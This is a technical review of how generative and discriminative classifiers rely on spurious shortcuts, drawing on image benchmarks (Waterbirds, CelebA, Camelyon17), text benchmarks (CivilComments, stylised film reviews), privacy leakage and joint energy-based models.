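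Effective robustness and practical benefit did not go together in these experiments. On Waterbirds, the diffusion classifier had no effective robustness, yet it more than doubled worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it had some, but a developer would do as well on blond men, and better on average, with a balanced discriminative network.

In the plots, each discriminative point is a separate training run, while the diffusion points for the main image datasets are checkpoints from a single run. The diffusion points therefore give little idea of how much the results would vary between training runs.

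### Size, encoder and pre-training

The diffusion model has 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative network has 26 million. To check whether size explained the results, Li and colleagues increased the discriminative network from ResNet-50 up to ResNet-152. Accuracy didn't improve on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW it improved only with the first increase in size. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger discriminative networks can be less accurate on the worst group.

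The check makes size an unlikely explanation, but the models still differ in size and architecture, since ResNet-152 has only about 60 million parameters. The researchers matched the models more closely in the text experiments, where both kinds of classifier had the same architecture and number of parameters.

The diffusion model was trained from scratch, but it works on compressed images rather than pixels. An encoder from an existing image generator first reduces each photograph from 256 × 256 × 3 numbers to 32 × 32 × 4, and other people had already trained that encoder on a large collection of images. The discriminative networks didn't use a pretrained encoder.

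Li and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with a much simpler one that cuts each image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and reduces each patch to four numbers. It does this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patches vary most. They fitted the encoder separately to each dataset, so it contains no outside information. Accuracy improved on two of the three datasets, and at Camelyon17's new hospital it rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They conclude that the pre-trained encoder made no consistent difference.

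That is fair for the three datasets as a whole, but on Waterbirds worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which cut the gain over ordinary training from 47 points to about 30. Some of the loss could come from the simple encoder, which reduces 192 numbers to four and may blur the details that distinguish birds. Training a discriminative network on the pre-trained encoder's output would help separate the two explanations.

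Data augmentation may also matter. The discriminative networks trained on random crops of each image. In Waterbirds, some crops would cut off most of the bird but keep the background and the bird's label, which could strengthen the shortcut.

Finally, Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CelebA. It did better than the same network trained from scratch but didn't reach the diffusion classifier's effective robustness. They call this comparison unfair to their own method because only the ResNet-50 was pre-trained.

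One would expect ImageNet pre-training to help little on CelebA, because ImageNet has no classes for hair colour and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found little benefit. But ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so Waterbirds would have been the harder test for the diffusion classifier.

### Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds

Outside this paper, researchers working on Waterbirds usually start from pre-trained weights and get very different results. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ordinary network starting from ImageNet weights. It reached a worst-group accuracy of about 75%, close to the diffusion classifier's 79.4%.

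Retraining the last layer on group-balanced images raised this to about 93%, and the same method gave about 88% on CelebA. Balanced images help because a linear classifier weights the background by how well it predicts the label. If the background is independent of the bird's appearance within each class, it contributes log 19, or about 2.9, to the log odds when background and label agree in 95% of images, and nothing when they agree in half.

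Li and colleagues included this method in their comparison, but without group labels it can only balance the classes, so it appears above as "class balancing". Even when waterbirds are as common as landbirds, most waterbirds are still on water, so the background still predicts the label. The method's 31.6% on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence about last-layer retraining as Kirichenko and colleagues intended it.

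| Method on Waterbirds | Pre-trained part | Group labels used to fit the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | No | 32.2% |
| Diffusion classifier, simple encoder | None | No | 61.7% |
| Ordinary training | Whole network | No | about 75% |
| Diffusion classifier | Encoder | No | 79.4% |
| Memorisation-aware training | Whole network | No | 88.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Whole network | Yes | about 93% |

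The figure for memorisation-aware training is the one Bayat and colleagues got when they chose the model without group labels. Pal and colleagues reached a similar 87.3% by applying their method to pre-trained features. So a developer who can start from pre-trained weights has discriminative options that beat the published diffusion result on Waterbirds, and not all of them need group labels.

With no pre-trained network and no knowledge of the shortcut, the generative classifier did far better than the discriminative ones. Its 79.4% therefore supports the claim that the training objective affects what a model learns from a small dataset. It doesn't support the broader claim that discriminative training can't solve Waterbirds. A fair comparison of the best scores would also start the diffusion model from pre-trained weights, which might raise its score too.

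Groups for last-layer retraining are easy to label when the spurious feature is a lake behind a bird. They are much harder to label when it is a combination of stain and scanner that differs between hospitals, and Camelyon17 is closer to this case. The diffusion classifier did well on Camelyon17 without group labels, and even better without the pre-trained encoder. Of the four results, this is probably the best argument for using a generative classifier in practice.

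### Evidence from other groups

Kasa and colleagues' 2026 experiments on tables of numbers and text favoured discriminative models. These results are evidence against a general rule that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but the experiments did not repeat the image tests. In their earlier comparison of text classifiers, Kasa and colleagues cited both the image benchmarks above and a 2025 paper by Stanley and colleagues as finding that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts.

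An earlier paper by Stanley, *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, describes synthetic brain scans that would suit this kind of test well. The software makes each scan by deforming a template of an average brain. One deformation changes the brain's overall shape, so that each scan looks like it came from a different person. Others change small regions, with one representing a disease and another a bias. The researchers derive the deformations from real scans, and the user chooses which ones to apply to each image.

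In such a dataset, the core and spurious features are known exactly. A researcher could enlarge the spurious deformation without changing its correlation with the disease, and test whether a diffusion classifier begins to rely on it. Researchers can't do this with Waterbirds or CelebA, because changing how conspicuous gender is in a photograph also changes much else.

Other groups have built diffusion classifiers for medicine. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, found theirs competitive with discriminative networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* introduces the diffusion classifier CytoDiffusion, partly because discriminative models perform worse when imaging conditions change or a cell type is rare. These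 papers make it less likely that diffusion classifiers' good accuracy depends on one laboratory's code. But a classifier can be competitive on average and still rely on a shortcut, as the CelebA networks did.

### The price of a prediction

A discriminative network classifies an image in one pass. On Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17, Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier took 200 passes per image, because they tested each of 100 noise draws under both labels. The network they used has 15 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. On FMoW, which has 62 classes, they tested each class with 100 draws and then the five best with another 400 each, for a total of 8,200 passes per satellite image.

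Diffusion classifiers take longer when there are more classes. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a single graphics card to identify a pet's breed from 37 options. An ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible classes, took about 1,000 seconds, even though they dropped unlikely classes early. At that rate, the 2,000 ImageNet photographs they used to test Stable Diffusion would take one card 23 days.

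They suggest several ways to speed this up, such as using smaller images, which can make it more than 16 times faster. Another is to have a weak discriminative model rule out the obviously wrong classes first, which also improved accuracy in their tests. On data with a strong shortcut, this could bring back reliance on the shortcut. If the discriminative model rules out "waterbird" because the background is a forest, the diffusion model never scores that class. With only two classes, ruling one out already decides the answer.

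Training is less demanding, taking about three days on one graphics card for each diffusion model. The larger risk is overfitting. On Camelyon17, a smaller diffusion model did significantly better on images from the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large, but on FMoW the larger model was better both in and out of distribution. On Waterbirds, the diffusion model's error on validation images began to rise late in training, while its classification accuracy fell.

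That link between the two is useful, because a developer can watch the validation error and stop in time without knowing anything about the groups. The quality of the generated images is a worse guide. On CelebA, the diffusion model was already 90% accurate, counting both classes equally, when its pictures still had obvious flaws. Li and colleagues give a simple reason why this can happen. Take any class-conditional model and mix it with a distribution of unrelated images that is the same for every class:

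p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x)

The added part is equal for all labels, so it never changes which label scores highest. With λ close to zero, the new model would generate almost only unrelated images but classify exactly as well as before.

The generated pictures can still show what a model has learned about a spurious feature. Li and colleagues generated a blond person from the same starting noise at several points in training, and the later pictures showed a man. They take this as a sign that the model was learning a weaker link between hair colour and gender. The evidence is weak, because 5.7% of the blond people in the training set are men, and a model that reproduced the link perfectly would also generate one sometimes. Counting the men in a few thousand generated pictures would be a better test.

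## Text classifiers: opposite results on toxic comments and film reviews

The effect of the training objective is easier to isolate with text than with images. For images, a diffusion classifier and a ResNet differ in almost every respect. For text, the same transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can be a discriminative or a generative classifier depending on where the label goes and which predictions count towards the loss. Two research groups have compared the two versions on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and got opposite results.

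### Three ways to use a transformer

Suppose the training data contain the comment "What a stupid idea" with the label "toxic".

| Construction | Order of the sequence | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | The four words | "Toxic", from all four words |
| Label first | "Toxic", then the four words | Each word, from the label and the earlier words |
| Label last | The four words, then "toxic" | Each word from the earlier words, then "toxic" from all four |

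A standard or label-last model processes a new comment once and gives a probability for each label. A label-first model processes the comment once per label, with the label placed first, and adds up the log probabilities of the comment's words. If "stupid" is five times as likely after "toxic" as after "not toxic", and the other three words in a four-word comment are equally likely after either, the comment is five times as likely under "toxic".

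The label-last model is the pseudo-generative classifier, and its loss is the hybrid objective with a weight of 1 on the text. As with images, the label makes up very little of that loss. When 11% of comments are toxic, the label contributes about half a bit, while a comment of 60 tokens at 5 bits each contributes 300 bits.

A variant hides the label and some of the words, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. This masked model is also pseudo-generative.

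### Li and colleagues' results on toxic comments

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differs from the training data, provides the usual version of CivilComments, with about 450,000 comments. Annotators marked whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black and white. Combining each identity with the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, gives 16 groups. If comments that mention gay people are toxic more often than average in the training data, a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

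Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch. Their standard classifier was an encoder, a transformer that processes each word using the words before and after it. Their label-first model was a left-to-right transformer, which uses only the earlier words. They also trained the left-to-right transformer in the other two ways, keeping the architecture and number of parameters the same.

| Training | Transformer | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
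|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Label only, classes balanced | Encoder | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Label only | Left-to-right | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Label last | Left-to-right | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Label first | Left-to-right | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The label-first model had the highest worst-group accuracy, ahead of Just Train Twice (55.6%) and Learning from Failure (49.4%). But it beat class balancing by only 3.3 points, and its average accuracy was 10.3 points lower than class balancing's, which is about 13,800 more mistakes on a test set of 134,000 comments.

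In the matched test, adding a text-prediction term to the label loss barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 35.7% to 35.4%. Li and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that modelling the text helps simply by teaching the network better features. The label-first model scored 26 points higher with the same architecture, so in this experiment it mattered whether the model knew the label when it predicted the text.

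The table also shows a large effect of architecture. When both models were trained to predict only the label, the encoder's worst-group accuracy was almost 18 points higher than the left-to-right transformer's. Comparing an encoder with a label-first model therefore mixes the effects of architecture and training objective, both of which may be large.

### Kasa and colleagues' results on the same dataset

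Kasa and colleagues (2026) compared BERT, a widely used encoder, with a masked model and with label-first and label-last versions of GPT-2, a left-to-right language model. They trained each model from scratch at three sizes (about 3, 30 and 120 million parameters) and also fine-tuned pre-trained versions. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Pre-trained |
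|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label only | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Masked model | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |

The two papers disagree about both remedies. Li and colleagues found that putting the label first helped and that adding the text term had no effect. Kasa and colleagues found that the label-first model did worse than BERT at every size, while the model trained on the text with the label last usually did better than BERT at the medium and large sizes.

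The opposite results on the text term are hard to compare directly because Kasa and colleagues tested a label-last GPT-2 against BERT, which changed both the architecture and the objective. They didn't report results for a GPT-2 trained on the label alone, which would be the equivalent of Li and colleagues' matched test. The closest comparison in their table is between BERT and the masked model, which both read text in both directions. In that comparison, the text term added 2 to 5 points to worst-group accuracy, except at the small size, where the masked model failed completely.

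Those gains come from a single run per model. *WILDS* notes that worst-group results on CivilComments vary more than average accuracy, because they depend on a smaller part of the test set. A gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance, but the label-last model's lead of 10 to 12 points at the medium and large sizes is less likely to be.

### How readily each model predicts "toxic"

The small label-first model probably had a worst-group accuracy of zero because it never predicted "toxic", rather than because of extreme shortcut learning. A classifier that labels every comment "not toxic" is right about all the harmless comments and wrong about all the toxic ones, whichever identities they mention. Its accuracy equals the share of harmless comments, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

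The weighted F1 scores that Kasa and colleagues report also support this inference. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The weighted version averages these scores, weighting each class by how common it is. If 88.6% of comments are harmless, a model that never predicts "toxic" has a weighted F1 of 0.833. The small label-first model and the small masked model both scored 0.833. If this inference is right, neither result is evidence about identity shortcuts, because a model that ignores the comment can't be using a shortcut in it.

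Average accuracy and weighted F1 together also give a rough estimate of how many toxic comments each of the other models caught. The table lists these estimates, which rounding could shift by two or three points, and the reported worst-group accuracy.

| Model | Medium | Large | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label only | 54% / 43.3% | 50% / 42.2% | 55% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 32% / 27.1% | 42% / 36.7% | 37% / 32.8% |
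| GPT-2, label last | 63% / 52.9% | 60% / 54.0% | 54% / 40.6% |
| Masked model | 61% / 48.3% | 60% / 44.2% | 61% / 50.0% |

By the same calculation, all these models wrongly marked only 2% to 5% of harmless comments as toxic. The worst group therefore almost certainly consists of toxic comments, and a model that predicts "toxic" more often will usually score higher on it.

If a model relies on identity, the share of toxic comments it catches should vary with the identity mentioned. A crude measure of this is the gap between the share it catches overall and the share it catches in its worst group. The gap is about 4 to 6 points for the label-first models and 8 to 11 for BERT. This doesn't show that the label-first models were fairer, because the gap tends to be smaller when a model catches few toxic comments. But given their smaller gap, their low worst-group accuracy isn't good evidence that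 they relied more on identity.

Li and colleagues' label-first model seems to have had the opposite tendency. It misclassified about 20.2% of comments. If 11.4% of the test comments were toxic, missing all of them would account for only 11.4 percentage points of that error rate. At least another 8.8% of all comments would have to be harmless ones that the model marked as toxic, which is about 10% of the harmless comments.

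A label-first model could show either tendency, depending on how it handles p(y), the frequency of each label. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1. In the earlier example, the words of "What a stupid idea" favoured "toxic" by 5 to 1. A classifier that includes p(y) gets odds of about 1.6 to 1 against "toxic" and labels the comment harmless, while one that leaves it out labels the comment toxic. Including p(y) changes the label from toxic to harmless for every comment whose words favour "toxic" by less than 7.8 to 1.

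Li and colleagues include p(y) in their general description of generative classifiers. For text, however, they describe choosing the label that gives the sequence the lowest loss. The label replaces the start-of-sequence marker, so the model never has to predict the label, which would amount to leaving p(y) out. Their standard classifier learned from unbalanced data, so its predictions include p(y). Kasa and colleagues say that their label-first rule assumes equally common classes, but the sum in their formula starts at the label, which would include p(y) if the model gave the label a probability. Including p(y) would explain why a small model that had learned little about toxicity always predicted the more common class. Alternatively, the model may have become better at predicting text after "not toxic" simply because it had seen that label almost eight times as often.

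Changing the threshold can have an effect this large. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) took ordinary networks trained on CelebA and multiplied each class's score by a class-specific constant, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8%. They chose the constants using validation images with group labels, and the best constants for worst-group accuracy differed from the best ones for average accuracy.

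This also affects the claim that label-first models have effective robustness on CivilComments. Lowering the threshold for "toxic" reduces average accuracy and, if the worst group is toxic, raises worst-group accuracy. That moves a classifier above the usual line relating average accuracy to worst-group accuracy without changing what it has learned. To test whether the threshold explains the result, researchers could vary it for each model and compare worst-group accuracy at the same average accuracy.

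The threshold can't explain all of these results, though. By the estimates above, Kasa and colleagues' large label-first model caught fewer toxic comments than BERT and also mislabelled more harmless ones (3.9% against 2.7%), so it was worse at recognising toxicity. Their large masked and label-last models had the same average accuracy and weighted F1, but their worst-group accuracies differed by 10 points.

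### Other differences between the two papers

The two groups also used different metrics to choose their models. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy on validation data, which gives the toxic and harmless classes equal weight. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives the harmless class almost eight times as much weight as the toxic class. A model that never predicts "toxic" scores 50% on class-balanced accuracy, the same as guessing, but 0.833 on weighted F1. Each group applied its own metric to all its models, so the choice of metric alone can't explain which kind of model performed better. It could still have helped the label-first model in one paper and hurt it in the other, if the rate at which that model predicted "toxic" changed a lot during training.

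Tuning may also matter. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates, weight decays and dropout rates for their label-first model and kept the settings that gave the best text predictions. Kasa and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.00002, for all their text models. That is typical for fine-tuning a pre-trained network but low for training one from scratch. Too low a rate would probably hurt a label-first model most, because it has to learn English before the label can affect its predictions. Both groups found that larger label-first models did better on CivilComments, which would make sense if the smaller ones hadn't learned to model the text well.

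Pre-training is a less likely cause of the disagreement, because Kasa and colleagues' models did not match Li and colleagues' results even when trained from scratch. But starting from pre-trained GPT-2 weights did reduce the label-last model's worst-group accuracy from 54.0% to 40.6%, below pre-trained BERT's 44.8%. The masked model improved to 50.0%. Most developers start from pre-trained weights, so for them the case for putting the label last is weak, at least with GPT-2.

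### Film reviews in two styles

Researchers can't control how strongly an identity correlates with toxicity in CivilComments, so Kasa and colleagues also created their own shortcut in short film reviews labelled positive or negative. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite each review in Gen Z slang or imitation Shakespearean English while keeping its opinion. For training, they varied the proportion of positive reviews in slang and negative reviews in Shakespearean English from 50% to 90%. For testing, they assigned the styles at random.

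When style matched the label in 90% of training reviews, the label-first GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The difference grew steadily as style matched the label more often, and it appeared at every model size.

GPT-2's accuracy collapsed on film reviews whose style conflicted with their opinion. Kasa and colleagues argue that difficulty reading imitation Shakespeare doesn't explain this, because it would have reduced accuracy on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike. The film-review results are better evidence of shortcut learning than the CivilComments results because positive and negative reviews are about equally common, so a model can't get a low worst-group score merely by predicting the more common label.

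The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the test with random styles, because the four groups there would be about the same size, and near-zero accuracy in one of them would limit overall accuracy to about 75%. It probably comes from reviews with the training mix of styles, where a rule based only on style would also score 90%. The high average therefore doesn't show that either model had learned much about opinions.

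BERT's 27% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it also relied heavily on style. As with the coloured digits, even an ideal classifier would follow the style when style and content conflicted, unless it could identify the opinion from the content correctly more than 90% of the time.

The label-first model's further loss may come from counting the style more than once. Suppose ten words in a slang review are each twice as likely after "positive" as after "negative". Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for "positive", but the words are all evidence of the same thing, the style, which alone gives odds of only 9 to 1. A good left-to-right model would avoid this mistake, because after a few slang words it would raise the probability of more slang under either label. A less accurate one could overcount the evidence, as naive Bayes does when a dataset lists the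 same measurement twice. The researchers give a similar explanation, that the model learns slang is typical of positive reviews and so gives a negative review in slang a low probability under its correct label. They saw the same pattern in their Gaussian experiments.

If overcounting is the cause, a style that runs through a whole text should hurt a label-first model more than a shortcut of one or two words. Identity mentions in comments are often a single word. Researchers could test this by inserting a single label-correlated word into each film review instead of rewriting the whole review.

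### When there are few labelled texts

The original argument for generative text classifiers concerned small training sets rather than shortcuts. *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Ng and Jordan's two regimes also appear in neural networks. It used LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and were common before transformers. With between 5 and 1,000 examples per class, the generative version was more accurate in almost all cases on five of six datasets. With the full datasets, of 115,000 to 1.4 million texts, the discriminative version was more accurate on all six. On Yelp reviews with five star ratings, the discriminative version scored 59.6% and the generative version 52.7%.

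They also introduced the classes one at a time, without showing the models earlier classes again. On a dataset with 14 classes, the discriminative network's accuracy fell to 8.3%, because it learned to predict whichever class it had seen last. A generative network reached 95.7%. It had first trained on unlabeled texts from all the classes, and then had to learn only a small set of new weights for each class. This is an advantage when the data change over time, but the experiment didn't test for spurious features.

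Kasa and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers in their 2025 paper, using nine datasets, three model sizes and training sets from 128 examples upwards. They trained everything from scratch and included a diffusion model for text, which learns to restore hidden words. The results depended on size:

- With one layer, all the models were close to guessing when examples were few, and only the encoder kept improving with more data.
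- With six layers, the diffusion model was best on small training sets, and the encoder overtook it on larger ones.
- With twelve layers, the label-first and diffusion models beat the encoder on small training sets, and the masked model was best on large ones.

The label-last model was generally less accurate than the label-first one when examples were few, and its results varied more between runs. With plenty of data, the label-last model was more accurate. Its results on CivilComments, which has 269,000 training comments, may therefore not carry over to a small dataset.

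The advantage on small training sets may partly reflect how long each model trained. The encoder trained for 30 passes through the data and the label-first model for up to 100, while the diffusion model trained for 200,000 weight updates. If the encoder's schedule was the same for the smallest training sets, 30 passes through 128 examples in batches of 32 would give it 120 updates, which is very few for a twelve-layer network starting from random weights. A fairer test would train every model until its validation accuracy stopped improving.

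Kasa and colleagues also damaged the test texts at random and measured how much damage lowered each model's F1 score by 10%. The twelve-layer encoder tolerated the removal of 51% of the tokens, compared with 38% for the label-first model and 47% for the label-last one. When random tokens replaced the original ones, the figures were 32%, 29% and 22%, respectively. The diffusion model did best in both tests. Random damage doesn't favour one label over another, so these results are weak evidence about shortcuts, but they count against the idea that generative classifiers are more robust in general.

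### What generative text classifiers reveal about their training data

Another drawback of modelling the text is increased privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a classifier to find out whether a particular text was in its training data, which could expose a patient's record or a private message. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared these attacks on different text classifiers in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*. They measured success as the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random new one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

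Their strongest attack based on output probabilities scored 0.62 against standard classifiers, 0.81 against label-first models, 0.76 against diffusion models and 0.56 against masked models, averaged over the datasets. The scores varied a lot between datasets, but the attacks were usually most successful against the fully generative models.

This happens because a label-first model gives each label a score of log p(x, y), which equals log p(x) + log p(y|x). The log p(x) term is higher for texts in the model's training data, whatever their label. Makroo and colleagues proved that an attacker's advantage is at most the sum of two parts, one from differences in p(x) and one from differences in p(y|x). Converting the scores to probabilities cancels p(x), so they recommend that developers publish only probabilities. This reduces the leak but, as the 0.81 shows, doesn't stop it.

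With large models, the best attack scored 0.77 against the label-first model and 0.55 against the label-last model's single-pass label predictions. When the researchers used the label-last model to score the whole sequence under each label, the attack scored 0.95. The label-last model had therefore memorised a great deal about its training texts, but its single-pass predictions didn't reveal it.

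Kasa and colleagues (2026) cite these attacks as a reason to doubt that generative classifiers resist shortcuts, since memorisation helps a discriminative network keep a shortcut. But a network keeps a shortcut by memorising the labels of the exceptions, and a model can memorise the wording of a comment without memorising those labels. Makroo and colleagues' internal measure, which compares the model's scores on training and test texts, showed more memorisation in the label-last models than in the label-first ones on all five datasets they list. Yet in Kasa and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, the label-last model had higher worst-group accuracy than the label-first one at every size.

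## Changing only the weight of the generative term in an image classifier

Li and colleagues could isolate the effect of a text-prediction term because the same transformer can be trained with or without it. A joint energy-based model allows a similar test for images. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed how to add a generative term to an ordinary image classifier's training loss without adding parameters to the network.

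### Getting p(x) from a classifier's scores

An image classifier gives each image x a score f(x, y) for every label y, and converts the scores to probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp f(x, y) / Σ exp f(x, y′)

The sum runs over all labels. Adding the same number to all of an image's scores doesn't change these probabilities, so an ordinary classifier makes no use of the overall level of the scores. Grathwohl and colleagues use it to represent how probable the image is:

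p(x) = Σ exp f(x, y) / Z

Suppose one photograph scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another scores 8 and 6. Both have an 88% probability of being a cat, but under the joint model the second is about 148 times as probable as the first. The constant Z makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for images of a useful size, so the model gives only relative probabilities for images.

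Unlike most hybrid networks, a joint energy-based model has no separate output layer for the label, so the generative term can change every weight that affects the label.

The generative term still doesn't depend on the correct label. Raising the score for a label raises Σ exp f(x, y) in proportion to that label's current probability. If a network gives a blond man a 90% probability of "not blond" because of his gender, the term pushes his "not blond" score up nine times as hard as his "blond" score. The term also pushes scores the opposite way on images the model generates, which cancels this effect if those images resemble the real ones. The term could therefore reduce the network's reliance on gender only indirectly, by changing the features that both scores depend on.

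### The training step

If s(x) is the logarithm of Σ exp f(x, y), the gradient of the generative term is:

∇ log p(x) = ∇ s(x) − average of ∇ s(x′) over images x′ drawn from the model

Without the second part, the network could raise s for every possible image, including random noise, and learn nothing about photographs. Drawing images from the model takes most of the work. One training step goes as follows:

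1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and calculate the cross-entropy loss.
2. Take starting images from a store of 10,000 previously generated ones, replacing about 5% of them with random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels of each starting image 20 times, each time in the direction that raises s, and add a little noise.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, raise s for the real photographs and lower it for the generated images.
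5. Put the generated images back in the store.

Each adjustment in the third step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier, so training is roughly 20 times slower. Starting from noise every time required at least 80 adjustments.

The generated images only approximate the model's distribution, which biases the generative gradient. To keep this bias out of the label term, Grathwohl and colleagues train p(y|x) with ordinary cross-entropy and use the generated images only for p(x). This gave 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they split the objective into log p(x|y) and log p(y) instead, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Both versions equal log p(x, y), so the drop probably comes from the approximations rather than the objective.

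Training also tends to break down. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the store occasionally supplied an image with an extremely low s, which produced a gradient orders of magnitude larger than usual. Limiting the gradients or ignoring such images either didn't help or made the results worse, so they restarted from saved checkpoints, lowered the learning rate or used more adjustments. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) also describes frequent restarts and attributes them to poor generated images.

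The problem persists in recent work. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, reproduced the original accuracy almost exactly, at 92.88%. But both of his runs, and two more with a different sampling method, collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. In the two runs with records of the collapse, test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within one epoch. The average s of the generated images dropped from about 0.3 to below −37, while the average for real photographs fell no lower than about −1. This fits the explanation that a bad stored image started the collapse, but Knopov didn't keep the records needed to identify one.

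Some newer methods avoid sampling during training by comparing each real example with randomly altered copies. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) tested energy-based models on 29 datasets, training some with sampling and some without. These models classified competitively but generated less realistic records than other joint models.

### Accuracy with many labels and with few

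An ordinary network of the same type scored 95.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.9% for the joint model. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation, a standard training aid, which by itself lowered accuracy to 93.6%. The generative term accounted for the remaining 0.7 points.

With only 4,000 labelled images, the joint model scored 74.9% and the discriminative baseline 78.0%. When Grathwohl and colleagues also gave the joint model the rest of the training images without labels, its confidence became a better guide to whether it was right, but its accuracy didn't improve. This is evidence against the idea that a generative term helps most when labels are scarce, at least for this kind of model.

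### Eleven models on a scale from discriminative to generative

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used joint energy-based models to ask which objective makes a network's vision more like a person's. For each of three training sets, they trained 11 networks with the same architecture and changed the weight α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They maximised:

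α × (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) × L_G + (1 − α) × L_D

L_D is the average of log p(y|x) and L_G is the average of log p(x). Training is purely discriminative at α = 0 and purely generative at α = 1. The fraction rescales the gradient of L_G to the size of the gradient of L_D, and the software recalculates it at every step. For example, if the L_D gradient has size 2 and the L_G gradient has size 200, the fraction is 0.01. After weighting, the two gradients are the same size at α = 0.5, and the L_G gradient is four times as large as the L_D gradient at α = 0.8.

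The rescaling compensates for the fact that pixels supply far more bits than labels do. No value of α between 0 and 1 corresponds to a fixed weight in the usual hybrid objective, because rescaling keeps the generative term's share of the gradient constant, while with a fixed weight that share can grow as the network fits its labels.

Even with this correction, training on ImageNet was slow. The researchers first compressed the photographs with a frozen, pre-trained autoencoder, and still allowed four or five days on one graphics card for each network, so one set of 11 could take up to 48 days of computing time. The compression doesn't seem to explain the results, because a discriminative network trained on pixels was about as accurate as the α = 0 network, and the autoencoder's own features did worse than the hybrids.

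### Six comparisons with people

The table lists what each benchmark compares with human responses, and the α that came closest to them.

| Benchmark | What it compares | Training images | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | Judgements of how alike distorted image patches look | ImageNet | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Ratings of how shiny 50 computer-generated surfaces look | Computer-generated surfaces | 0.5 |
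| Uncertainty | How about 50 people divide their labels for each image | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 |
| Errors | Which altered images people and the network get wrong | ImageNet | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape and texture | Choices when an object's shape and texture conflict | ImageNet | 0.5–0.6 |
| Informative regions | Which parts of a photograph matter for recognising the object | ImageNet | 0.3 |

A hybrid network scored best on all six benchmarks. This is fairly weak evidence that α matters, because nine of the eleven values of α produce hybrids. If α had no effect and each winner were picked independently at random, hybrids would win all six benchmarks about 30% of the time. Chang Ortega and colleagues also trained only two or three networks for most values of α. Their stronger evidence is that several of the scores rise and then fall as α increases, rather than varying erratically.

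The purely generative network (α = 1) isn't trained to match scores to labels, so it can't do well on the three benchmarks that require naming an object. On those benchmarks, only the comparison between the hybrids and the discriminative network is informative.

The gloss benchmark is fairer, because the researchers fitted a separate linear classifier to the generative network's features. The hybrid at α = 0.5 matched human ratings best, and the discriminative network beat the generative one. In 2021, Storrs and colleagues had found that a generative network beat a discriminative one, but the two networks had different architectures. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that this difference explains the earlier result.

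### Shape against texture

The shape and texture benchmark uses images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Researchers count how often a network's label matches the shape and how often it matches the texture, and ignore all other answers. Shape bias is the share of the counted answers that match the shape. It is about 0.96 for people.

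In Chang Ortega and colleagues' networks, shape bias rose steadily with α, and the best hybrids came close to 0.7. An intermediate α still did best on the benchmark, apparently because the researchers measured distance from human performance on accuracy and shape bias together.

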